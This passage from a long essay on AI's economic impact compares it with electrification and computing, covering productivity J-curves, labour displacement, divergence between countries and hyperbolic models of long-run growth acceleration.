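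UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* finds the same pattern among users. AI reached 1.2 billion people in three years, and nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries. In some high-income economies two in three people use AI tools, while in many low-income countries the figure is close to 5 per cent. AI has arrived quickly by historical standards, but with a large gap in use from the start. These figures understate the gap, because a person who asks a chatbot one question a month counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

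The Council uses the comparison to support American dominance in AI, while UNDP wants governments to widen access and protect people who might lose out. The Great Divergence alone does not justify either policy. Britain's experience after 1880 also suggests that an early leader may not stay ahead, although the Council may be right that investment in AI brings large gains in the meantime.

Schellekens describes two ways AI could increase inequality between countries. The first is a capability gap, which opens when rich countries have the infrastructure and skills to benefit from AI and poor ones do not. The second is a vulnerability gap, which arises because rich countries can pay to retrain people whose jobs disappear, while countries such as Viet Nam and the Philippines may lose jobs and lack the public money to respond. He also reports that estimated productivity gains from AI are 3 to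 5 per cent in finance and less than 1 per cent in agriculture. A country with many farmers and few bankers would therefore gain less even if it adopted AI as widely as a rich one.

The kind of worker AI replaces could also matter. The Council cites research by Cristian Alonso and colleagues, who estimate that AI would raise American GDP by between 4.7 and 19.5 per cent in the long run. The gains are highest if AI mainly replaces unskilled labour, and in that case countries also diverge. This is plausible because poorer countries often compete by offering low-cost labour, which would lose much of its value. But current AI seems to affect clerical and other office work more than manual work, so the effect on poorer countries may depend on how much robots improve.

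These mechanisms are reasonable grounds for concern, but they don't justify much confidence about the outcome. UNDP warns in its report only that AI may widen inequality between countries. Schellekens went further at the launch, saying that AI was "heralding a new era of rising inequality", according to Khaleej Times' *AI could increase divide between rich and poor countries, UN report warns* (2025). He added that countries had converged over the previous fifty years. Anyone who forecasts a second divergence therefore has to explain why AI would reverse a trend that continued through the spread of computers and the internet.

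### China's recovery and the short wait for AI

China accounts for much of that convergence. Tooze, in *Modern growth surges*, quotes the economist Branko Milanović's calculation that Chinese income per person grew by 8.1 per cent a year from 1978 to 2022. At that rate income doubles about every nine years and would have multiplied by 31 over the period.

The Maddison Project's 2020 edition implies much slower growth. Its estimates rise nearly ninefold, from $1,513 in 1973 to $13,102 in 2018. Even if incomes did not grow between 1973 and 1978, growth over the next forty years would have averaged only 5.5 per cent a year. The difference arises partly because the project uses estimates by the economist Harry Wu, which generally show slower growth than the official statistics. A good reason to prefer the lower growth estimates is that, as Our World in Data explains, projecting the official rates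 backwards would put Chinese incomes between 1890 and the early 1950s well below what people needed to survive.

At either rate, China grew far faster than Britain did during its industrialisation. China could copy and buy production methods that other countries had spent generations developing. But it seems to have needed about two centuries to return to its earlier position relative to Britain. China's income was about 35 per cent of Britain's in Maddison's estimate for 1820 and 34 per cent in the Maddison Project's estimate for 2018. The two estimates use different prices and methods, so the comparison is only approximate.

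Catching up also took enormous physical effort. China had to build power stations, factories and railways before it could use much of what other countries already knew. Tooze notes that Chinese coal consumption rose to four times the highest level the United States ever reached.

AI software can move between countries far more easily than heavy industry. According to a November 2025 Microsoft report cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, the best American models were only 11 months ahead of the best from Israel, the last of the seven countries with a model among the world's top 200. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so firms can use AI even if their country hasn't trained its own model. A long adoption lag, like China's behind industrial Europe, is therefore much less likely for AI.

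Even with a short adoption lag, the intensity gap would remain. Running a downloaded model requires computers and reliable electricity, and firms need people who know how to use it. The Council considers it possible that poorer countries could avoid some of this investment by using AI on smartphones, much as many of them skipped landlines for mobile phones. Phones would be enough for translation or medical advice, but automating a factory would require much more.

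AI might also make it harder for other countries to follow China's route out of poverty. Developing countries have usually moved workers from farms into factories and later into services. Vickers and Ziebarth worry that further automation could remove the factory jobs and leave much of the population of the poorest countries in subsistence farming. Call centres, another source of jobs in some countries, are also exposed to AI. A country could therefore receive AI within a year of its release, use it widely, and still lose the export industries it had hoped would help it catch up.

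## Why did electricity and computers take decades to pay off, and who gained?

In 1899, nearly two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. David (1990) estimates that their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) calculate that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929.

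### From the central shaft to the rebuilt factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to explain why electricity took decades to pay off. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned iron or steel shafts that ran along the ceiling the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned from morning to night, however few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, a whole room, and sometimes the whole factory, stopped work.

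The first manufacturers to use electric power for heavy machinery put a motor where the steam engine had been and left the rest of the system unchanged. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. This made sense at the time because the mill could draw power from a dam upriver, and the owners had to replace only the power source in a system their workers already knew how to run.

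In the 1890s some firms divided their machines into groups and gave each group its own motor and short shaft. This arrangement, called group drive, let a factory run one department without turning the shafts in all the others, and put workshops in separate wings. It typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product, so the saving lowered total costs by less than 1 per cent.

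Under unit drive, the next arrangement, every machine had its own motor. This usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Machines in a group rarely all worked at full power together, so their shared motor could be sized for the average load. A motor serving one machine had to handle that machine's maximum load, so the combined capacity of the motors was often five to seven times as large as under group drive.

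The return on this expense came from the factory's layout. Without shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order that materials passed through them, move them when the product changed, and run cranes above any part of the floor. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported from manufacturers' experience that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The manufacturers who spoke at engineering meetings were probably the satisfied customers, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

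Engineers understood electricity's potential about twenty years before its effects appeared in national productivity. David and Wright give two main reasons for the delay. First, owners of serviceable steam or water-powered factories had little reason to scrap them, and adding a motor to an old building brought only part of the benefit. Second, electricity remained expensive until after 1914, when large regional power stations began to replace generators in individual plants. That change depended on politics as well as engineering, because utilities first had to escape regulation by town governments and attract capital for wider networks.

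When investment boomed in the 1920s, firms built single-storey factories designed for unit drive. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. In the figures Devine reproduces, output per hour in manufacturing rose by 72 per cent over the decade. Output per unit of capital, which had halved over the previous forty years, rose by 52 per cent. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

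Electricity was probably not the only common cause. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States, but the war and then new laws ended this mass immigration. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 per cent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers responded by choosing workers more carefully and keeping them longer. David and Wright argue that the surge came from these changes combined with electrification, so we can't count all of it as a delayed gain from electricity.

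A country that adopts a technology late can evidently copy the equipment in a decade or so and still miss much of the productivity gain, as Britain did with electricity. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster, and by the end of the 1930s they used electric power about as widely. Total factor productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6 per cent a year before the First World War to 1.9 per cent between 1924 and 1937, which was still far below the American rate. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American employers could hire high school graduates who learned new routines quickly, while Britain let apprenticeship decline without replacing it.

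### The computer's late and short boom

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This mismatch became known as the Solow paradox or productivity paradox. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) collects figures showing that American output per hour in private business outside farming grew by about 3.1 per cent a year from 1950 to 1972, 1.3 per cent from 1972 to 1988, and only 0.8 per cent from 1988 to 1996, even as personal computers were filling offices.

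Computers took decades to pay off partly because they were still a small share of what firms used. They provided 0.56 per cent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and 13.8 per cent in 1990. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that hardware and software together added about 0.26 percentage points a year to output growth between 1987 and 1993, too little to offset a slowdown of two points. David also pointed out that the microprocessor in 1990 was about as old as Edison's light bulb and power stations had been in 1900, when hardly any factories had benefited from electricity.

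He adds an explanation specific to the personal computer. In the 1970s, manufacturers sold machines designed for one job, such as preparing contracts or insurance forms. In the 1980s, firms replaced these with personal computers, which could do many jobs but weren't organised around any one of them. Writing a business letter now involved company style sheets, file servers, backups and someone to fix the printer. Owning a computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. The letters looked better, but many offices did not produce more per hour of work.

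Productivity growth then recovered, and David's comparison seemed vindicated. American output per hour rose by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1995 to 2004, according to a 2017 article by the economist Chad Syverson. Some of the improvement came from the computer industry itself, because statisticians count a faster machine at the same price as more output. But growth fell to 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2015. Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, reports that the slowdown affected 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

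Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, argues that AI forecasters should give as much attention to the early end of the computer boom as to the late start of electrification. The productivity gains of the 1920s began an era of fast growth that lasted into the 1970s, while the computer boom lasted about ten years. Krugman also notes that the great boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technologies. The history of the dynamo gave economists good reason not to give up on computers in 1990, but they could not use it to predict how long the gains would last. David and Wright had warned in 1999 that the similar adoption figures might be a coincidence, and that nobody could predict the computer's path from the dynamo's.

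### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) explain the early disappointment differently in *The Productivity J-Curve*. They argue that statisticians fail to count part of what firms produce. A firm that adopts a general purpose technology has to train staff and redesign procedures. The new skills and procedures are assets, like machines, because they help the firm produce for years. National accounts record the wages of the people who do this work but mostly leave out the assets they create.

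Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year. For two years, it takes ten of them off production to redesign its procedures. All 100 workers then use the new procedures to make a total of 105 units a year for five years, until the procedures become obsolete.

| Year | Goods made each year | Unrecorded asset built each year | Measured productivity | Productivity with the asset counted |
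|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1–2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3–7 | 105 | 0 | 105 | 100 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year and rises by nearly 17 per cent in the third. On a graph it dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J. The last column stays constant because the workers spent part of the first two years making something valuable that nobody recorded, and the extra five units in the later years came from that investment, as they might have from a new machine. The firm still gained, since it gave up 20 units and got back 25.

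If the firm instead permanently assigned four workers to renewing its procedures, the other 96 might make 96 units and the procedures might add five, so output would settle at 101 units a year. Measured growth would then be correct, at zero, even though the accounts still omitted the investment. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect the error in growth rates to fade once a technology matures.

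Researchers use share prices to estimate the size of these unrecorded assets. If firms with an extra million dollars of computer equipment are worth five million dollars more, investors must be valuing something besides the equipment. The other four million dollars is an estimate of the value of training and procedures and the cost of putting everything in place. The method assumes that investors value firms correctly. The estimate may also be too high if a technology company's shares are expensive because it has little competition or because investors are too optimistic.

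After correcting for assets related to software and computer hardware, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by only about 0.3 percentage points a year over those thirteen years, whereas growth in output per hour had slowed by about 1.5 points. Most of the gap already existed in 2004, so official statistics must also have missed some growth during or before the boom years. The J-curve describes well what happens when firms adopt a technology, but it explains little of the slowdown after 2004.

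Not every firm reaches the upward part of the curve. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, describe research on American hospitals that bought electronic medical records. Hospitals in cities with many health technology specialists cut their costs, though only after several years. Elsewhere, hospitals still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. An average can therefore rise after a dip even when many organisations have paid for a new system and never learned to use it well.

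### Who gained, and who lost their place

Factory workers who kept their jobs in the 1920s did well, as the wage figures show. Employers with electrified plants particularly wanted workers with a high school education. They needed people who could read instructions, learn one new task after another and work reliably, since one mistake could now hold up a whole line. According to David and Wright, the schools had not taught these workers specific industrial skills. Europeans kept out by the new immigration laws did not earn these wages, and American averages do not include them.

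Computers favoured educated workers more strongly. The pay gap between American college graduates and people who had finished only high school widened sharply after 1980. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane explained why in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Computers of that period could do only tasks whose rules a programmer could write down. They could therefore replace clerks who checked and filed records, but they made engineers and managers more productive by giving them cheap calculation and information. The paper estimated that this mechanism could account for 60 per cent of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

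The same mechanism helps to explain job polarisation, the decline of middle-wage work relative to work at the top and bottom of the pay scale. Bookkeepers, typists and machine operators earned middling wages for tasks that followed explicit rules. Cleaners and care workers earned less, but their work was harder to automate because no programmer could write rules for tasks such as making a bed in an untidy room. Many displaced clerks and factory workers, or the young people who would once have replaced them, had to choose between more education and worse pay. Imports and the movement of factories abroad also removed middle-wage jobs.

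The best evidence on who loses in a single occupation comes from telephone operators. In the early twentieth century, operators connected calls by hand, and the job was among the most common for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches, which let callers dial for themselves, in more than half of the American network. Cities changed over in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, compares what happened to young women's work in a city after its changeover with what happened in cities still waiting.

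The number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent after a city changed over. Yet women who reached working age afterwards were no less likely to have a job than they would have been without the change. Growth in office work such as typing, and in services such as restaurants, made up for the lost positions.

Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross followed them from one census to the next, using family trees to find those who had changed their surnames on marriage. A decade later, former operators in cities that had changed over were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working. Total employment figures don't show this loss.

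Among the English bootmakers, by contrast, the change mainly hurt the young. Machines spread through their trade over decades, whereas a telephone exchange changed over on a set date. So the abruptness of a change affects which generation it hurts, even when the number of lost jobs is similar. The operators, as a group, also benefited from an economy that was already creating other work for young women. If automation had reached every kind of office job at once, later entrants might have fared worse.

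### Will AI take as long?

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that AI will also be slow to pay off. They call electricity a normal technology too, so the term does not mean that AI is unimportant. They distinguish between the invention of better AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Invention can be very fast without the other two speeding up, because organisations have to learn what a product is good for, change their routines and settle who is responsible for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades.

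They think it will be slowest where errors are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that performed well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. They also distrust user counts as a measure of adoption. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but most did so rarely, and workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

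ITIF supports a similar conclusion with a different argument. It says that the ideas behind AI have developed steadily since the 1930s and that recent progress owes more to data and computing power than to any breakthrough. This is weaker evidence about how fast a technology spreads, because the science behind the dynamo was also decades old by 1900, when factory owners were still waiting for cheap power.

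AI departs most clearly from the old pattern in how quickly it gained users. It reached 1.2 billion people in three years, according to UNDP figures, while electric motors took about twenty years after the first power stations to provide 5% of factory power. People can use chatbots on phones they already own, and firms can try them without demolishing a building, which removes much of what delayed the electric motor. But occasional use of a chatbot is more like installing a motor in an old factory's basement than building a new factory.

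The delay seen with electricity and computers is easier to recognise inside firms. Baily and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made call centre staff 14 per cent more productive and helped programmers finish a task 56 per cent faster. They also cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. A firm might save time without saving money if its staff use the time for something else. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports that Census Bureau data show a J-curve among American industrial firms that adopted AI, in which production was disrupted in the short run and most firms improved later.

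Software offers the most informative test, because programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched developers who began using AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared how often each group made commits, which are saved changes to code. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. Adding assistants that a programmer directs step by step brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

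Finished software increased much less. Releases rose by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People still have to decide what to build, check the code and approve the release, and these steps now slow the rest of the process. Commits are an imperfect measure because an agent may save its work more often than a person would, but this does not explain why app use failed to grow.

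The study estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other. In a hypothetical formula with this elasticity and equal weights on AI and human effort, doubling the AI contribution raises output by 21 per cent, and no amount of AI can raise it by more than 26 per cent unless people do more as well. The real limit depends on how much of the work still needs people, and that share can shrink. Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign the factories that used them, AI may take over some of the checking and planning that now slows releases. Demirer suggests that AI tools can remove such bottlenecks where the work does not depend on technical or institutional knowledge.

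The speed of improvement also differs from the 1890s. Programmers went through three generations of AI tools in a few years, and each raised coding activity further. Frequent change could shorten the delay if each generation needs less reorganisation, or lengthen it if firms keep having to abandon procedures they have just built.

Employment among young workers may be a second departure from the old delay. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. If firms had barely begun to use AI, few people should have lost their jobs to it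 yet.

The timing allows another explanation, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic stopped doing so. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen allow for this by comparing workers within the same firm. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all of a firm's staff equally, but not of one that fell mainly on junior programmers, whom companies often stop recruiting first when money is short. Managers may also have cut junior hiring before AI could do the work, because they expected that it would.

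If AI is the cause, the people it has hurt first are more like the young men who could not enter bootmaking than the telephone operators who lost their jobs. This is a little surprising because AI seems to help beginners most. In the call centre experiment, the least experienced staff gained more than the experts, whereas earlier computers mainly benefited people with more education. But employers can manage with fewer novices if an AI assistant helps each one perform like a colleague with several years' practice.

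## Does the long record of economic growth point to another acceleration?

Electrification and computing each raised American productivity growth only temporarily, but over thousands of years the world economy's growth has sped up enormously. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars. The earliest doublings probably took millennia, while the latest took about 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Forecasters of explosive growth cite this record because it suggests that a large acceleration would have precedents.

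Economists think growth may have jumped a few times from one fairly steady rate to a much higher one, or may have sped up continuously as the economy got larger.

### Foraging, farming and industry

Hanson (2000) takes the first view in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. He fits three exponential curves to estimates of world output over the past two million years, using a formula that lets one growth mode replace another abruptly or gradually.

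| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | 144 times |

For the mode before foraging, Hanson uses the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years. He then assumes that the next speed-up will resemble one of the three earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by the factor of each earlier speed-up gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

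Hanson dates the change by assuming that a mode lasts for about as many doublings of output as an earlier one did. Foraging lasted for 8.9 doublings and farming for 7.6, which would have put the next mode in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings moves the dates to 2067 and 2075. In a later post, *Flexible Law Wins*, Hanson calls another transition overdue, but a missed date may also mean that his rule is wrong. In the final version of his paper, from December 2000, he describes the evidence as only weakly suggesting a new mode within a century.

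The estimated chance of another acceleration depends heavily on whether we count time in years or in doublings of output. Two transitions in the past 12,000 years imply a chance of less than 2 per cent per century. But Hanson's three growth modes cover about 26 doublings, and at the recent pace output doubles about five times a century. Two transitions in 26 doublings would make the chance of another in the next hundred years roughly one in three. Hanson counts in doublings because a larger economy may produce more attempts to find a new way to grow. This is plausible, but two transitions are too few to test it.

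The forecast of a doubling time in weeks also depends on the formula. Hanson fitted a simpler one, the sum of four exponential curves, under which the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to four years. The two formulas fit the data almost equally well, with an average error of 1.8 per cent for the simpler one and 1.7 per cent for the version in the table, so the data cannot support a precise forecast.

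Growth since 2000 has also been slower than Hanson's preferred version implies. In his formula, the growth rate when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year in 2020. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of only 3.7 per cent a year.

### Acceleration from more people and more ideas

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published an influential model of continuous acceleration. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, so a larger population, which has more ideas, can make everyone more productive. For most of history, people turned higher output into more surviving children instead of a higher standard of living, and those children had ideas in their turn. An economy with this feedback grows faster as it gets larger:

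dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Here Y is output, t is time, and a and b are constants. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is always a, and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, so the growth rate rises and doubling times shrink as the economy gets larger.

To find the path of output, we can rearrange the equation as Y^(−1−b) dY = a dt and integrate from a starting level Y₀:

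Y = (Y₀^(−b) − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks over time, and when it reaches zero, at t = 1 ÷ (abY₀^b), output becomes infinite. Since aY₀^b is the growth rate at the start, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 ÷ (b × the current growth rate).

Suppose b is 0.5 and an economy with an output of 100 is growing at 2 per cent a year, so a is 0.002. Output becomes infinite after 1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.02) = 100 years.

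| Year | Output | Growth rate (% a year) | Output if growth had stayed at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 100 |
| 50 | 400 | 4 | 272 |
| 75 | 1,600 | 8 | 448 |
| 90 | 10,000 | 20 | 605 |
| 99 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 724 |

The first doubling takes 29 years, the second 21 and the third 15. Each takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a hundred years. For the first few decades, the two paths would be hard to tell apart in noisy data.

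Kremer fitted an equation of this kind to estimates of world population going back a million years. Two versions of his calculation put b at 1.03 and 1.22, so the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size.

Roodman fits the equation to world output instead and adds random shocks. In his model, a plague or a lost invention can delay growth for centuries, and a lucky discovery can bring it forward. His preferred estimate of b, from data since 10,000 BC, is 0.55. In half of the futures that the fitted model generates from 2019, output becomes infinite by 2047. The standard error of that date is 8 years, which gives a 95 per cent range of about 2031 to 2063.

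That range covers only uncertainty within one version of the model. Adding three observations from before 10,000 BC moves the median to 2041, and using annual figures after 1950 as well moves it to 2060. When Roodman fits the model to population alone, the median is 2175, probably because the worldwide fall in birth rates after the 1960s departed so far from the earlier pattern.

The rule for the time remaining shows another weakness in the 2047 date. A curve with b at 0.55 that becomes infinite 28 years after 2019 must already be growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. If the curve instead starts from the actual rate of 3.7 per cent, it becomes infinite in the late 2060s, and that date will keep moving later for as long as growth does not speed up.

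### Why nobody expects infinite output

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted two thousand years of population estimates. They projected that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, evidently as a joke. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as Roodman recounts in a less technical article for Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for.

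Roodman does not take his model's projection of infinite output literally either. The equation treats growth as continuous, as though each discovery immediately raised output everywhere, but inventing something and building the equipment to use it take time. It also assumes that people keep investing in the same way however strange their circumstances become, and it leaves out the limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. When Roodman adds a stock of natural resources that production uses up, simulated output rises sharply and then collapses to zero.

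Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, interpret the infinity in a hyperbolic growth curve as a sign that one pattern of growth is about to give way to another. Their fits to population and output both give a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, and they suggest that the slowdown in population growth after 1970 means the change has already begun. On this interpretation, a boom, a collapse or a gradual levelling off could follow a good hyperbolic fit, so the fit is little help in predicting which will happen.

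Growth can also accelerate forever without reaching infinity at any date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of a growth rate that rises with the logarithm of size, which produces doubly exponential growth. Past acceleration is therefore weaker evidence that growth will reach infinity at some date. A forecast of explosive growth does not need such a date, since a world economy growing at a steady 30 per cent a year would already be extraordinary.

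### How reliable are the early figures?

The hyperbolic reading depends on growth having accelerated long before the Industrial Revolution, and the evidence for those centuries is very poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population estimates Kremer and Roodman both use, acknowledged half in jest that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early figures.

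Estimates of output rest on further assumptions. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC, and for most dates before 1500 he assumes that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows average income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although wages in England rose after the Black Death. One of his margins of error, for AD 1, is plus or minus 75 per cent.

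Hanson's prehistoric data have a similar problem. For around 750,000 BC, he relies on a paper that estimates the population at half a million. Roodman found that the paper's own figures for land area and population density multiply to 9.65 million. He wrote to the author, who readily assumed that the paper contained a mistake.

Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all his figures, changing the oldest the most, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors that all run in the same direction have little effect on the result. The test is less informative about uneven errors. If one figure is much too low and the next is about right, the data will show an acceleration that never happened.

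Garfinkel examined several other datasets, some of which use radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to estimate population. Most did not clearly show hyperbolic growth, and he judged the best-supported ones to be in slight tension with it. When he fitted population growth up to 1700, his estimate of b ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, as well as values that would eventually produce explosive growth. He concludes that we know very little about growth before modern times, and that a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

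His alternative is plausible because farming societies differed from industrial ones in many ways. They got most of their energy from plants and animals, did little organised research, and owed much of their growth to clearing land and spreading crops. In *The Industrial Revolution*, Clark finds that England's efficiency growth rose from almost zero to almost 1 per cent a year within about 50 years of 1800. Roodman's model also fits this period poorly. When he fits it only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 is higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulated histories, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 are similarly surprising.

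Other evidence makes the break look less sharp. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) finds the Industrial Revolution almost exactly on trend when it plots output against doubling time, though it calls this analysis very crude. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that English productivity began to grow around 1600, which also supports a slower transition, at least in England.

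The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a good argument for some earlier acceleration in the discussion under Garfinkel's post. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate would have produced about a 13,000-fold increase in the 10,000 years before AD 1. No plausible error in the early figures is that large. But Christiano accepts that the argument depends on the estimate for AD 1. If population only doubled in the 1,500 years after AD 1, the same calculation gives a believable hundredfold increase before AD 1, and the evidence for acceleration between farming and industry mostly disappears.

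Roodman replied in the same discussion that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether b equals 1, as in Kremer's work, although any value above zero makes growth accelerate. He also objected that a story about distinct transitions can fit almost any data unless its supporters specify how much random variation they allow. He was still open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and thought the episodes might all be in the past. His first point is right, so Garfinkel's results do less damage to the general idea of acceleration than to Kremer's version of it. But a statistical model cannot make up for missing data on how many people were alive in AD 1.

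Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, answers Garfinkel differently. He argues that if industry was a new mode of growth, another could follow, and that Hanson's attempt to extrapolate from the earlier modes also points to a dramatic change this century. Karnofsky admits that there are no strong reasons for new modes to follow any particular pattern, and that his case for explosive growth would be somewhat weaker if it had to rely on them. I think it would be weakened more than he suggests. Under a hyperbolic law, we should expect further acceleration unless something prevents it, whereas a history of separate transitions shows only that such changes are possible.

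### How large was Britain's acceleration?

Forecasters who set aside the ancient data can still argue for another acceleration using British figures, which are better. In July 2026 the economist Matt Clancy noted that British growth per head rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07 to 1.02 per cent a year. The same multiple would raise a modern economy's growth from 2 per cent to about 29 per cent, well within the range of explosive growth. Clancy argues that the multiple exaggerates the change, because even ten times 0.07 per cent is only 0.7 per cent, and single years with that much growth were already common before the rise.

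He therefore compares the increase with how much growth varied from year to year:

equivalent growth today = growth today + (1.02 − 0.07) × (variation today ÷ variation before the rise)

Clancy's result is growth of about 2.8 per cent a year, which is about 0.8 percentage points higher than today if growth today is 2 per cent. For this to correspond to an increase of 0.95 points in pre-industrial Britain, annual growth now must vary about 84 per cent as much as it did then.

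He is right to distrust the multiple. When the initial growth rate is close to zero, a small error in it greatly changes the multiple, and estimates of early British growth differ by more than a small error. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* reports Crafts's estimate that output per head grew by 0.31 per cent a year from 1700 to 1760. From that rate, the rise to 1.02 per cent is little more than threefold.

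| What carries over to today | Growth per head today, starting from 2% |
|---|---|
| A multiple based on 0.07% | 29% |
| A multiple based on 0.31% | 6.6% |
| An increase of 0.95 percentage points | 2.95% |
| An increase scaled by yearly variation | 2.8% |

But yearly variation is a questionable yardstick too. In an economy of farmers, output rises and falls with the weather, and a good harvest followed by a bad one leaves nobody richer in the long run. Sustained growth compounds, so 0.07 per cent a year makes people about 7 per cent richer after a century, while 1.02 per cent makes them almost three times as rich. The later average could therefore still be unusual, even though many single years had matched it.

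The scaling also makes the forecast depend on factors with no obvious connection to how much a new technology can contribute. Errors in the early figures add to the apparent variation in growth before the Industrial Revolution, so worse early data would lead us to forecast a smaller acceleration today. Calmer business cycles would also lower the forecast, because they reduce the variation in modern growth.

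Clancy's scaling is better suited to judging whether people at the time would have noticed the change in growth. They might well have missed it for decades, just as we might take several years to distinguish 2.8 per cent growth from a run of good luck. We cannot use the scaling to predict how large the next acceleration would be, and the British record alone is not enough to choose a row of the table. Even the lowest row would matter a great deal over time, since income grows about sevenfold in a century at 2 per cent and sixteenfold at 2.8.

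### Steady growth in the United States

American output per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, with no lasting acceleration. Roodman's average since 1820 is 1.7 per cent. Railways, electricity and computers all spread during this time, so anyone who expects AI to behave like those technologies has good reason to expect growth of about 2 per cent to continue.

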